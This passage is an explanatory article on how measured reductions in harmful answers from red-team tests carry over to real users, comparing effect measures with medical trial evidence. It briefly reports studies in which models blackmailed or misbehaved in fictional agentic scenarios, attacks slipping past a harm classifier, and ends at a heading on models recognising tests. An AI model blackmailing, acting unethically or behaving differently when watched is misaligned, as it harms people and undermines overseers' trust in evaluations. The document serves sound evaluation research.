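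Software has no comparable protection. Suppose a training flaw makes the old model put a slur in 20 of every 100,000 answers, whatever the subject, and the fine-tune removes only this fault. Among users, the harmful rate falls from 40 to 20 per 100,000. On the red-team prompts, where 30% of answers are harmful for other reasons, it falls by only 14 per 100,000, because 6 of the 20 answers with a slur would have been harmful without it.

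The risk difference is therefore nearly constant, and it would be almost exactly constant between any two populations where other harm is rare. The risk ratio is 0.5 among users and 0.9995 on the red-team prompts. In a run of 1,000 red-team prompts, the expected change is about a seventh of one answer, so the test would miss a fine-tune that halves the harm to users. This mechanism can't explain the 24-point drop in the running example, because a fault large enough for that would also have spoiled at least a quarter of users' answers.

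Colnet and colleagues make a more general case for the difference by proving that, among collapsible measures, only the risk difference (or a rescaled version of it) can separate a treatment's effect from the baseline both within strata and in the whole population. If a fine-tune removes 10 harmful answers per 100,000 turns in short conversations and 30 per 100,000 in long ones, the overall reduction depends only on the share of turns that come from each type. To average risk ratios, a developer also has to know the rate of harmful answers in each stratum before the fine-tune.

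The theorem doesn't show that the difference within a stratum is the same for test prompts and users. Because rates lie between 0% and 100%, it also applies only at baselines that leave room for the effect. Colnet and colleagues use Russian roulette as a counterexample. The difference is one sixth of the people who would otherwise survive, so it shrinks towards zero as the baseline death rate rises.

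The difference is more useful for measuring the harm that a fine-tune adds. When harm is rare, the added risk is almost equal to *b*, whatever the exact baseline, so a constant survival ratio also means a nearly constant difference. Huitfeldt and colleagues connect this to an old recommendation in medicine to think in terms of "relative benefits and absolute harms". A developer could follow it by reporting the percentage of existing harm that a fine-tune removes and, separately, the number of new harmful answers it causes per 100,000 turns.

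### A shift in the log-odds: the case for the odds ratio

A language model gives each possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. As a simplification, suppose that its first word settles whether it complies with a dangerous request or refuses. The gap between the scores for complying and refusing is then the natural logarithm of the odds of complying, or the log-odds. If a fine-tune raises the score for refusing by 2.3 on every prompt, it divides the odds of complying by about 10, and the odds ratio is 0.1 everywhere. The risk ratio is not:

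| Old model complies | New model complies | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47.4% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 9.1% | 0.18 |
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.11 |
| 0.04% | 0.004% | 0.10 |

At a 90% baseline, the odds of a harmful answer fall from 9 to 0.9, which lowers the probability from 90% to 47.4%. A developer who tests on such prompts will report a relative reduction of 47%. If each user's prompt has only a tiny probability of drawing a harmful answer, the relative reduction among users will be about 90%, so the test's risk ratio understates it.

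In medicine, too, Doi and colleagues argued in 2020 for moving from the risk ratio to the odds ratio. Huitfeldt and colleagues report that they claimed the odds ratio is independent of baseline risk. This is true in the sense that any odds ratio is possible at any baseline between 0% and 100%, whereas a risk ratio of 2 is impossible once the baseline exceeds 50%. But that limit matters only for treatments that raise the risk, so it gives no reason to prefer the odds ratio for a fine-tune that lowers harm. Showing that an odds ratio could stay constant also doesn't show that it does, and Xiao and colleagues replied to Doi that in practice odds ratios are not portable between populations either.

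Huitfeldt and colleagues also prove that switches can't keep an odds ratio constant. If every switch is equally common in two groups, it is just as common in the group formed by merging them. So if switches determined the odds ratio, all three groups would have the same one. That is possible only if the two original groups already have identical rates, or if the treatment does nothing.

An intervention that shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every prompt can have a different odds ratio for the whole set. Suppose the old model complies 90% of the time on half of the test prompts and 10% of the time on the other half. With an odds ratio of 0.1 on every prompt, the rates fall to 47.4% and 1.1%. Compliance across the whole set falls from 50% to 24.2%, which is an odds ratio of 0.32.

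The proof doesn't rule out the log-odds shift, because the shift changes the probability of a harmful answer a little on every prompt instead of completely on some. The odds ratio may therefore suit models better than it suits patients. But the mix of prompts still matters. Applying the overall odds ratio of 0.32 to users would predict a fall from 40 harmful answers per 100,000 to 13. The true figure would be 4 if the harm is spread over many prompts that each rarely produce it, and 21 if it comes from a few prompts on which the old model complies 90% of the time. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to rerun the old model many times on both the test prompts and the users' prompts that led to harm.

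### When training fixes some prompts and breaks others

Fine-tuning can also make some answers worse. For example, training a model to be gentler with distressed people might stop it from mocking them but make it more likely to agree with their delusions. Both *f* and *b* are then above zero, and none of the four measures stays constant when the baseline changes.

Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson (2018), in *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes*, give an example in which the same treatment lowers risk in one population and raises it in another. In both populations, the treatment prevents the outcome in 95% of people who would otherwise have had it and causes it in 1% of everyone else. Where the baseline risk is 5%, the risk falls to 1.2%, a risk ratio of 0.24. Where the baseline is 0.5%, the risk rises to about 1%, a risk ratio slightly above 2.

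Developers usually go from a high baseline to a very low one, which is the dangerous direction. The table keeps the red-team result at a drop from 30% to 6% and varies only the share of harmless answers that the fine-tune breaks:

| Harmless answers broken | Expected among 1,000 red-team prompts | Harmful answers to users, per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.07 | 18 |
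| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7 | 108 |

In the last row, the fine-tune makes the model almost three times as harmful to users, yet the red-team set would probably contain at most one of the answers it broke. The whole benefit disappears once the fine-tune breaks about one in 3,100 harmless answers. Huitfeldt and colleagues derive the error in a forecast that assumes a constant risk ratio. When the target's baseline is far lower than the test's, the forecast is too low by almost exactly *b*.

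Cinelli and Pearl calculate what can be learned from a single trial by assuming only that *f* and *b* are the same in both populations, without assuming that the effect runs in one direction. For roulette in New York, the death rate must lie between 16.8% and 20.8%, a narrow range because the two cities' baselines are close. For the running example, the same formula gives a range from 8 to about 8,600 harmful answers per 100,000 turns. At the upper end, every harmful answer from the new model is a reply to a prompt that the old model handled safely.

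A developer can check individual prompts to see whether this happened, but should run each one many times on both models. If the old model answers a prompt harmfully half the time and the new model a tenth of the time, then in about one in twenty pairs of runs the old answer will be harmless and the new one harmful. Such a pair would suggest that the fine-tune broke the prompt, even though it made harmful answers less likely.

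A second test set with a different baseline helps more. Cinelli and Pearl imagine that Chicago also runs a roulette trial, in which deaths rise from 10% to 25%. The two trials give two equations for the two unknowns, and the only solution is that roulette saves nobody and kills one in six. If Chicago's baseline had been 5% instead, the solution would have included a negative probability, so the researchers would have known that the shares differ between the cities.

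Suppose our developer also tries a milder set of prompts, on which harmful answers fall from 1% to 0.3%. The risk ratio is only slightly worse, at 0.3 instead of 0.2. But if the shares are constant, solving the two equations implies that the fine-tune fixes about 80% of harmful answers (*f*) and breaks about one harmless answer in 970 (*b*), and the forecast for users is 111 harmful answers per 100,000. Alternatively, the fine-tune may break nothing and fix 70% of the harm on the milder set instead of 80%. A third test set could help to decide between these explanations, because each pair of sets should give the same *f* and *b* if the shares are constant.

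Cinelli and Pearl tried the method on three trials of vitamin A for young children. From two Indonesian trials, they estimated that the supplement prevented 35% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred (with a plausible range of 21% to 48%) and caused almost none. They then predicted that 98.9% of treated children in a Nepalese trial would survive, which matched the result. The match is weak evidence, since 98.5% of the untreated children in that trial also survived. The risk ratios in the three trials are more persuasive, because they were similar (0.73, 0.70 and 0.71) even though the baseline risk ranged from 1.1% to 4.6%. This is close to what Sheps's rule would predict for a treatment that only prevents deaths.

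### Modelling the outcomes instead

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim approach transport without choosing an effect measure. They draw the causes of the outcome in a graph called a selection diagram, with arrows from causes to effects and a square marker wherever two populations may differ. If researchers can measure enough variables to block every path from the markers to the outcome, they can carry over the outcomes themselves. Otherwise, the graph alone gives them no grounds for a forecast.

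In the Russian roulette example, death rates differ between Los Angeles and New York for many unrecorded reasons, so the simplest causal diagram has a marker pointing straight at death, and no forecast from one city to the other is possible. Huitfeldt and colleagues objected that this approach ignores common knowledge about revolvers, and said it was "throwing the baby out with the bathwater". Pearl (2019) answered in a blog post also titled *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*. He argued that their results rest on an assumption about how the causes of death combine, and that adding this assumption to a causal graph is enough to derive them.

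The refined diagram in the paper with Cinelli splits the causes of death into poor health, which may differ between the cities, and bad luck with the revolver, which doesn't. Either one is enough to kill a person. People who would have survived without playing can die only from bad luck, so their chance of dying if they play is one in six in both cities. This gives the same 20.8% as the survival ratio.

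The two sides now agree on the mathematics. In their 2022 paper, Huitfeldt and colleagues reproduce their own result using the kind of graph that Cinelli and Pearl introduced. The two sides still disagree about where an analyst should start. Huitfeldt and colleagues would start with the measure that Sheps's rule recommends, then look for reasons why it might vary. They consider modelling the outcomes much more ambitious, because the model must include every cause of the outcome that differs between the populations. Cinelli and Pearl would start with the causes and accept that a measure is constant only if this follows from those causes.

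In their vitamin A example, the constant shares follow from a model in which every death comes from a disease that the supplement might prevent. If some children die of causes that vitamin A can't affect, the shares need not be constant, even if those causes are equally common everywhere. Someone who assumed a constant risk ratio, instead of starting with the causes of death, might never have thought to ask about these other causes. The same question arises for a fine-tune when half of the harm to users comes from conversations that it doesn't affect.

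Huitfeldt's objection is strong in medicine but much weaker for language models, because the developer has a record of the complete input. A developer with users' past conversations can estimate the outcomes directly by giving those conversations to the new model and grading its responses.

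## How stable each measure has been across medical trials

Medical researchers widely believe that relative effects carry over better than absolute ones. Most of their evidence comes from meta-analyses, which combine several trials of the same treatment. The share of untreated patients who have the bad outcome often differs between these trials, so researchers can calculate each measure in every trial and see which varies least.

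### Forecasting one group from another

The blood pressure data in Colnet and colleagues, with a baseline stroke risk of 20% in the moderate-risk group and 1.5% in the mild-risk group, allow a small version of this comparison. Suppose researchers had the full result for one group but only the baseline for the other. Each measure would give them a different forecast of the risk with treatment:

| Measure assumed constant | Mild group, forecast from the moderate group | Moderate group, forecast from the mild group |
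|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 0.9% | 12% |
| Odds ratio | 0.82% | 13% |
| Risk difference | −6.5%: impossible | 19.4% |
| Survival ratio | 108% without a stroke: impossible | 19.5% |
| Actual result | 0.9% | 12% |

The risk ratio was 0.6 in both groups, so either group's ratio correctly predicts the other group's risk with treatment, and the odds ratio comes close. Subtracting the mild group's reduction of 0.6 percentage points from the moderate group's untreated risk of 20% gives a possible figure, but it misses more than nine tenths of the benefit. Doctors would have to treat 13 patients at moderate risk to prevent one stroke, compared with 167 at mild risk.

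Colnet and colleagues use these figures to illustrate the measures and give no margins of error. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* describes a clearer test of whether the risk ratio or the odds ratio stays constant, a British trial of ultrasound for infants with suspected hip problems. Among infants whose doctors strongly suspected a problem, ultrasound cut the share who received hip treatment from 97% to 68%. Among those with a moderate suspicion, 32% received treatment without ultrasound. With ultrasound, that share would fall to 23% if the risk ratio were constant, or to about 4% if the odds ratio or risk difference were constant. The actual figure was 28%, which is statistically compatible only with a constant risk ratio.

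### Surveys of thousands of meta-analyses

Researchers can't tell from one trial which measure is the most stable in general. Even trials of the same drug in similar patients would differ somewhat by chance, so researchers compare the scatter of the trials' effects with the scatter that chance would produce. They commonly use the *Q* test, which checks whether the effects lie further from their average than their margins of error can explain, and *I*², which estimates what percentage of the scatter reflects real differences between trials. An *I*² of 0% means that chance could account for all of the scatter. In a survey, researchers calculate both statistics for each measure in many meta-analyses and compare the results.

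Deeks (2002), in *Issues in the selection of a summary statistic in meta-analysis*, compared how consistent each measure was across the trials in 551 systematic reviews. Risk ratios and odds ratios were, on average, about equally consistent, and both were more consistent than risk differences. In a second sample of 114 meta-analyses, treatments meant to prevent a bad outcome had the largest absolute benefits in the trials with the highest baseline risk, as Sheps's rule predicts. But Deeks advised against choosing a measure for a particular treatment just because it varied least, mainly because most meta-analyses contain too few trials to show which measure is most consistent.

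A far larger survey by Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, had similar results. It covered 64,929 meta-analyses from the Cochrane Library, a collection of systematic reviews on health care. With the most common method of estimation, *I*² was 0% for about 56% of the risk ratios and odds ratios and for 48% of the risk differences. In about 40% of the meta-analyses, *I*² was more than one percentage point higher for the risk difference than for the ratios, and in 10% to 15% it was lower by at least that much. The *Q* test found significant variation in the risk difference but not in a ratio in about 10% of cases, and the reverse in about 1%. The pattern was similar in a subset of 3,125 meta-analyses, one per review.

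### The power objection

These surveys may partly measure how sensitive the tests are. *Is the risk difference really a more heterogeneous measure?* (Shrier, Poole and VanderWeele, 2015) shows that a test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, can depend on the scale.

In their example, 20.6% of patients in one population go into remission with or without the treatment. In the other population, the treatment raises remission from 27% to 46%. The treatment works in only one population, so its effect varies between the two on every scale. With 75 patients in each group, the test detects this variation 47% of the time on the risk difference but only 35% of the time on the odds ratio. Other researchers had found exactly these two percentages in real meta-analyses and taken them as evidence that the risk difference is less stable. The same calculation gives about 27% for the risk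 ratio, which would make it look the most stable of the three. With other numbers, the test detects the variation more often on the odds ratio than on the risk difference.

*I*² has the same problem, because it also compares differences with margins of error. If two trials observed exactly the rates in this example, *I*² would be about 71% for the risk difference, 59% for the odds ratio and 46% for the risk ratio. Zhao, Slate and colleagues list several other weaknesses of *I*² and present their results only as supporting evidence.

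In a 2016 letter, Schmidt, Dudbridge and Groenwold accepted the objection about statistical power but still thought the risk difference was less stable, and they pointed to theoretical grounds for preferring the odds ratio. For example, a treatment that raises remission from 27% to 46% adds 19 points, but it can't add 19 points where more than 81% of patients reach remission without it, a limit the odds ratio doesn't have.

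VanderWeele, who co-wrote the objection, also quantified this argument with Ding in *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* (2015). They consider two populations, each with one rate under treatment and one without. They pick three of these four rates at random and ask whether any value of the fourth would make the effect the same in both populations. Such a value always exists for the odds ratio, three quarters of the time for the risk ratio, and two thirds of the time for the risk difference. If all four rates have to be below 10%, it exists three quarters of the time for both the odds ratio and the risk ratio.

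Their calculation treats every combination of rates as equally likely, and they concede that real outcomes may not follow that pattern. Linbo Wang (2022), in *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations*, shows that the result depends heavily on this assumption. Wang describes the same populations with a different, deliberately artificial set of quantities, and treats all values of those as equally likely instead. A constant risk ratio is then always possible, but a constant odds ratio isn't always. Wang concludes that such arguments reflect which quantities people find natural to work with, and can't establish which effects are stable in nature.

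On the hip trial's figures, a constant odds ratio was arithmetically possible but badly wrong. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on meta-analysis, still uses the argument from arithmetic, repeating the claim by Doi and colleagues that one odds ratio can hold across widely varying baselines while one risk ratio cannot.

A baseline rate of 0.04% cannot fall by 24 percentage points, so it would help a developer to know which ratio to trust instead. But the surveys find little reason to prefer either ratio.

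### Whether the ratio drifts with the baseline

Even if a ratio is more stable than the risk difference, it may still change as the baseline falls. Murad, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Variability of relative treatment effect among populations*, looked for such changes in 27,692 Cochrane meta-analyses, which included nearly 227,000 studies. They sorted the studies in each meta-analysis into thirds by control-group rate and tested whether the relative effect differed between the thirds. The difference was statistically significant in at least 12% of the meta-analyses in every version of the test, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The share was higher among meta-analyses with more studies or a wider range of baselines. More studies give the test more power, so some of the meta-analyses that showed no difference were probably too small to detect one.

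Xiao, Chu and colleagues (*Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*, 2021) examined how each ratio correlates with the baseline in 20,198 Cochrane meta-analyses. The more stable ratio varied by medical setting, and neither was stable in all of them. The paper also accuses Doi and colleagues of reasoning in a circle by assuming a model in which the odds ratio is constant and then showing that it carries over under that model.

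Studies of this kind can show a false pattern because they use the control group's rate both as the baseline and to calculate the effect. Suppose that every trial of a drug has 100 patients in each group, and that the true risk of stroke is always 20% without the drug and 10% with it, so the true risk ratio is always 0.5. By chance, one trial records 24 strokes in its control group and another records 16, while both record 10 among treated patients. The first trial reports a risk ratio of 0.42 and an absolute reduction of 14 points, and the second reports 0.63 and 6 points. On a graph of effect against baseline, the drug seems to work better in patients at higher risk, although the true risks are the same in both trials.

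The artefact is largest when trials are small and their true baselines are close together. As a partial remedy, Murad, Wang and colleagues ran a check in which they sorted trials by the rate of bad outcomes in both groups combined. With this sorting, a chance excess of bad outcomes in the control group makes the drug look better and a chance excess in the treated group makes it look worse, so the two errors tend to cancel. A hierarchical model is a fuller solution because it treats each trial's true baseline as unknown and the recorded rate as a noisy measurement of it. Murad, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical models that address measurement error are needed*, call for such models in any study of how a treatment's effect varies with the control group's rate.

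A developer comparing several sets of test prompts has an easier remedy. The old model can answer every prompt twice. The first round of answers gives the baseline and the second is used to calculate the risk ratio, so chance variation in the baseline doesn't affect the ratio.

Trials with different baselines also tend to differ in other ways. Glasziou and Sanders (2002) list the length of follow-up, the dose and the control group's treatment among the possible reasons that effects vary. Ideally, they write, researchers would study the causes of variation within trials rather than between them. By the same reasoning, it is safer for a developer to compare strata that the same grader labelled in the same test than to compare published results from different laboratories.

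If the risk ratio changes with the baseline, researchers can estimate how. *Factors explaining the heterogeneity of effects of patient decision aids* covers trials of materials that inform patients about their options. It fits a curve that predicts the risk ratio for accurate knowledge from the baseline, which is the share of control patients who have accurate knowledge. At a baseline of 50%, the predicted ratio is 1.4. A curve like this is most reliable within the range of baselines in the trials.

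### How far the trials reach

Baselines differed by a factor of about 13 between the two groups in the stroke example, three in the hip trial, and about four across the three vitamin A trials. In the running example, the red-team baseline of 30% is 750 times the users' 0.04%.

Most medical trials are too small to provide evidence about a baseline as low as the users' 0.04%. The studies in Murad, Wang and colleagues' collection had an average of 113 patients. If half of them were in the control group, a single bad outcome there would give a rate of one in 56, or about 1.8%, which is 45 times the users' baseline. If the true rate were 0.04%, about 98% of such control groups would have no bad outcomes. Murad, Wang and colleagues excluded studies with no events, and Cochrane, the organization behind the reviews, advises that such studies contribute no information about either ratio. Some trials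 are much larger, but there is the least evidence at the low baselines that matter most to a developer.

A risk ratio can look stable across the baseline risks that trials cover and still change greatly at much lower ones. Suppose a drug prevented 40% of strokes but caused a stroke in one of every thousand people who would otherwise not have had one. Its risk ratio would be 0.60 at a baseline risk of 20% and 0.67 at 1.5%, and reliably distinguishing those ratios would take more than 100,000 patients at the 1.5% baseline in each arm of a trial. At a baseline of 0.04%, the same drug would triple the risk.

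## How the choice of test prompts changes the measured effect

A developer writes or picks every prompt in a test, whereas medical researchers mostly study whichever patients come to them. Two developers can therefore compare the same pair of models on different prompts and report very different reductions in harm, with both results correct for the prompts used.

### Shares of harm and shares of prompts

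Suppose a fine-tune works well against instructions for crimes, with a risk ratio of 0.1, but does little about answers that encourage a user's delusions, where the ratio is 0.8. Both ratios are the same in the test and among users. The developer runs both models on 1,000 prompts:

| Category | Test prompts | Harmful answers, old → new model | Risk ratio | Share of old model's harm in the test | Share of old model's harm among users |
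|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime instructions | 200 | 150 → 15 | 0.1 | 50% | 10% |
| Encouraging delusions | 800 | 150 → 120 | 0.8 | 50% | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 300 → 135 | 0.45 | 100% | 100% |

As with short and long conversations earlier, the overall ratio is an average of the categories' ratios, weighted by each category's share of the old model's harm. That is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45 in the test and 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.73 among users. The developer therefore measures a 55% reduction in harm while users get 27%, even though the fine-tune reduces harm within each category by the same proportion in both settings.

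The crime prompts are a fifth of the test but get half the weight in the overall ratio, because the old model fails on 75% of them and on only 19% of the others. If the developer swaps them for 200 milder crime prompts, on which the old model fails 25% of the time, failures in that category become 50 for the old model and 5 for the new one. The overall ratio then rises to 0.63, even though the models, the categories and the number of prompts in each are unchanged. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) makes the general point that a benchmark counts each question equally, so the choice of questions determines how much each level of difficulty counts, and conclusions can change under the mix of difficulties that the evaluator cares about.

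The risk difference instead weights each category by its share of prompts. The overall difference is −16.5 points, the weighted average of −67.5 points for crime instructions and −3.75 points for delusions. The difference within each category still depends on how hard its prompts are.

The odds ratio has no such weights, as the invented trial from Colnet and colleagues showed. Each arm has 100 women and 1,000 men:

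| Group | Rate of the outcome, untreated → treated | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80% → 40% | −40 points | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Men | 99.4% → 96.5% | −2.9 points | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| Everyone | 97.6% → 91.4% | −6.3 points | 0.94 | 0.26 |

With nine women for every man, the overall odds ratio would be 0.19 instead of 0.26. Changing the mix of categories in a test set can therefore change a fine-tune's overall odds ratio, even if its odds ratio is the same in every category. The overall risk ratio doesn't depend on the mix when the risk ratio is the same in every category.

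To calculate the number of turns needed to prevent one harmful answer across groups, the developer should average the risk differences first and then take the reciprocal. In the blood pressure data, doctors had to treat 13 patients at moderate risk or 167 at mild risk to prevent one stroke. If the two groups were the same size, averaging these numbers would give 90, but the correct figure for all patients together would be about 23.

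### Prompts kept because a model once failed

Developers often build a test set out of past failures, as OpenAI did with its Challenging Prompts. Some of those failures were partly due to chance, so the failure rate on these prompts would tend to fall on a retest even without an intervention.

Suppose a developer runs the old model once on each of 10,000 user prompts. The model has an 80% chance of giving a harmful answer to each of 200 "stubborn" prompts, a 10% chance for each of 2,000 "occasional" prompts, and no chance for the rest. The run produces about 360 harmful answers, 160 from stubborn prompts and 200 from occasional ones, and the developer keeps those 360 prompts as a test set.

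By construction, the old model failed on every prompt in the set. If the developer runs the same model on them again, it will fail on about 148 (80% of 160 plus 10% of 200), or 41%. An unchanged model appears to have lost 59% of its harm. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In general, a prompt with failure probability *h* enters the set with probability *h* and then fails again with probability *h*, so the expected rate on a second run is

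Σ *h*² / Σ *h*

with the sums taken over all the candidate prompts. This equals 100% only if every prompt that can fail always does.

Suppose a fine-tune halves the model's probability of failing on each prompt. The new model will fail on about 74 of the 360 prompts. That looks like a 79% reduction from the original 360 failures, but the correct figure is 50%, measured against the 148 failures from a second run of the old model. The developer should therefore always rerun the old model on the chosen prompts and discard the answers used to choose them.

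Real prompts do draw unsafe answers intermittently. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on 5,694 safety prompts, first 5 times each and then 150 times each. The rate of unsafe answers was 7.5% in both rounds, as expected when the prompts stay the same. But the number of prompts that drew at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 in the first round to 1,554 in the second. Their figures imply that those 1,554 prompts drew unsafe answers in about 28% of their runs on average.

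The amount a rate falls on a second run will vary with the subject of the prompts. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small models with five random seeds. At the most random setting, 13% to 24% of prompts received different labels on different runs, depending on the model. Even with random word choice switched off, 5% to 12% did, partly because of rounding in the hardware and noise in the grading. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable. Fewer than 16 of 20 answers had the same label for 89% of these requests, compared with none of the 15 prompts about self-harm.

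### What a rerun leaves uncorrected

A rerun gives a fair baseline for the kept prompts, but stubborn prompts are still overrepresented among them. Suppose a different fine-tune cuts the failure rate on stubborn prompts from 80% to 8% and has no effect on occasional prompts. On the kept set, harmful answers fall from 148 to about 33, a risk ratio of 0.22. Across all 10,000 prompts, they fall from 360 to 216, a risk ratio of 0.6.

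A set built from the old model's failures also omits the prompts on which only the new model fails. If this second fine-tune makes the new model fail on 1% of the 7,800 previously safe prompts, it adds 78 harmful answers, all to prompts outside the kept set, and the ratio for the whole pool rises to 0.82.

An experiment on programming shows how much the choice of test prompts can change the measured effect. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to predict what short programs print. The first test consisted of 889 programs that the original model had got wrong in all four attempts. On a rerun, the original model got 12 right, while four separately trained versions got between 92 and 131 right after one round of training. Schröder then drew a new test of 2,340 programs without regard to which ones the original model could answer. On this test, the first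 round of training raised average accuracy only from 8.3% to 8.7%, a gain that could easily be chance.

On the new exam, accuracy fell by 37 percentage points on the programs that the original model had answered correctly and rose by 4 points on the much larger number that it had missed. The two changes almost cancel, but an exam made only of the original model's failures leaves out the losses. Rerunning the original model didn't reveal the problem, because it was set to give the same answer every time. Another model of equal ability would have made different mistakes. When Schröder retrained one version on the same data with a new random seed, one of the two models got 87 programs right that the other missed, and missed 57 that the other got right.

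A developer can treat both models equally by searching as hard for the new model's failures as for the old one's, or by testing both on prompts chosen without looking at either model's answers. Prompts that made a third model fail are a compromise, but they work less well if that model is closely related to the old one, since the two will probably share weaknesses.

Developers can also select among models rather than prompts. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on general instructions five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the share of unsafe requests fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. If a developer trains five versions and releases the one with the best test score, that score is partly luck, and the developer needs to test the model on fresh prompts to learn how much.

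### Prompts that resemble the training data

A fine-tune may work best on prompts like those in its training data. If the test prompts also resemble that data, the measured relative reduction in harm will overstate the reduction for users who ask about other things.

The clearest evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026). They tested the company's Claude Sonnet 4 model in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmail, and it misbehaved in 22% of them. Training it on thousands of similar situations in which the model behaves well cut the rate only to 15%, but training examples that included more ethical reasoning cut it to 3%, and a larger set of those cut it to about 1%. This kind of training brought no improvement on separate automated audits, which did not resemble the training situations.

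They also tried a much smaller training set of a different kind, in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. The resulting model did as well on the original test, where both models had a risk ratio of about 0.14 or lower, and better on a broader audit. A developer who had only the original test couldn't have told which model was safer elsewhere.

How well training carries over to unfamiliar prompts also depends on the model. In another experiment, Anthropic trained two open models on single-turn chats that followed a written specification of good behaviour, then tested them in situations where they had to act on their own. Misbehaviour fell from 68% to 48% in one model (a risk ratio of 0.71) and from 54% to 14% in the other (0.26).

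Safety training on one category of harm can still make a model safer more broadly. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a model that gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They trained some versions on a broad range of harms and others only on harassment or only on illegal acts. The narrowly trained versions were less safe than the broadly trained ones on a general test, but even the least safe of them had a harmful answer rate about 56 percentage points lower than the original model's, a risk ratio of roughly 0.4. It is hard to explain a reduction that large as memorized refusals.

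In one comparison, the ratio was nearly the same on familiar and unfamiliar subjects. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, compared two ways of training on pairs of safe and unsafe answers: in random order, and in stages from easy to hard. They separated harm categories that were common in the training data from those that each made up less than 5% of it:

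| Harm categories | Harmful answers, random order → staged | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common in training | 16.5% → 4.4% | −12.1 points | 0.27 |
| Rare in training | 29.7% → 7.5% | −22.2 points | 0.25 |

Kumar and colleagues emphasize that the reduction in percentage points was nearly twice as large in the rare categories, which follows from the higher baseline there. The relative reduction was almost identical in the two groups, so the overall risk ratio would be about 0.26 at any mix of them. These figures are rough, since both staged rates are below 9.9%, the average the paper reports across its benchmarks. The paper also compares two kinds of safety training, and the ratio between a trained and an untrained model might not be as constant across the groups.

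Researchers trained a classifier to distinguish their test prompts from training prompts, to find out how unfamiliar the test prompts were. Given one of each, it would pick out the test prompt at least 96% of the time, compared with about 50% when both came from the training data. A developer could do the same with user prompts, then calculate the risk ratio separately for test prompts close to the training data and those far from it. If the ratio is worse for the distant test prompts and most user prompts are also distant, the forecast should use the ratio for distant prompts.

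### Zeros and missing harms

A category in which the old model never fails has no risk ratio, and new harm there is easy to miss in the overall ratio. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports that fine-tuning WildGuard, a model that screens text for harm, on ordinary instructions raised the share of attacks that got past it from 9.2% to 17.1%. A repair method then lowered the share to 3.6%, an overall risk ratio of 0.21, but the share for physical harm rose from 0% to 10%. The paper attributes this rise to the repair data, which included too few prompts about physical harm.

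Some prompts have a measured failure rate of zero only because they were run too few times. Qwen never failed on 4,923 prompts in Broadwater and Broadwater's first five runs, but it failed at least once on 16% of them in the next 150. More runs can turn a zero into a small rate, which makes it possible to calculate a ratio. The extra runs can be concentrated on prompts similar in meaning to known failures, since those are more likely to produce failures. When the 4,923 prompts were ranked by this similarity, the top tenth contained 2.4 times as many of the prompts that failed only in the later runs as a random tenth would have.

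If a test omits a category of harm, more runs won't show how the fine-tune affects it, but the developer can still work out how much the omission might matter. Suppose that real users get 40 harmful answers per 100,000 turns, and that 30 of these fall into categories that the test covers, with a risk ratio of 0.2. The fine-tune will reduce those 30 to 6. If it doesn't increase harm in the untested categories, between 0 and 10 of the other answers will remain, for a total of 6 to 16. The test sets no upper limit on the total if the fine-tune might increase harm in those categories.

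### What reweighting can repair

If test prompts and user traffic differ only in their mix of known groups, such as crime instructions and delusions, reweighting the test results to match the mix in user traffic fully corrects the estimate.

The developer can also group prompts by difficulty, which can be measured by rerunning the old model. For the fine-tune that helps only with stubborn prompts, the kept set gave a ratio of 0.22. The ratio is 0.1 for the 160 stubborn prompts and 1 for the 200 occasional ones. Each kept prompt represents one harmful answer to a user, so the correct weights are 160 and 200. The weighted average is then 0.6, which is the true figure for the old model's existing failures. As with baselines earlier, the developer should use one batch of runs to sort the prompts and another to calculate the ratios, so that the same chance errors don't affect both.

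This works because the kept prompts were all the failures in a sample of user traffic. Prompts that a red-teamer invented don't represent users' harm in any known proportion, so the developer has to get the weights from harmful answers in the logs.

Harm category, language and conversation length are easy to record for both test prompts and user traffic, but combining them soon produces too many groups. Ten categories, five languages and three lengths make 150 combinations, and a test of 1,000 prompts has an average of fewer than seven for each. The developer can assume that a change of language multiplies the risk ratio by the same factor in every category and at every length, and make the same assumption about length. This leaves 16 numbers to estimate instead of 150. However, if a fine-tune fails only in long Hindi conversations about self-harm, this method will make it look slightly worse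 in several groups instead of useless in that one.

If a test set lacks prompts in some languages, the developer can translate English ones, and if it lacks long conversations, the developer can add scripted earlier turns. Either addition lets the developer calculate a ratio for the missing cases. But an English-speaking red-teamer thought of the translated questions, and people who write to a chatbot in Swahili may be asking for different things.

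## Differences between the tested model and the deployed system

Better-chosen prompts make a test more like user traffic, but users talk to a product in which the developer has added instructions, filters and tools to the model. Users also react to the product's answers. The model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

If such a difference multiplies both models' harm rates by the same factor, the risk ratio stays the same and the risk difference changes by that factor. If it multiplies one model's rate by a larger factor than the other's, the ratio changes too.

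### Tests that the model recognises

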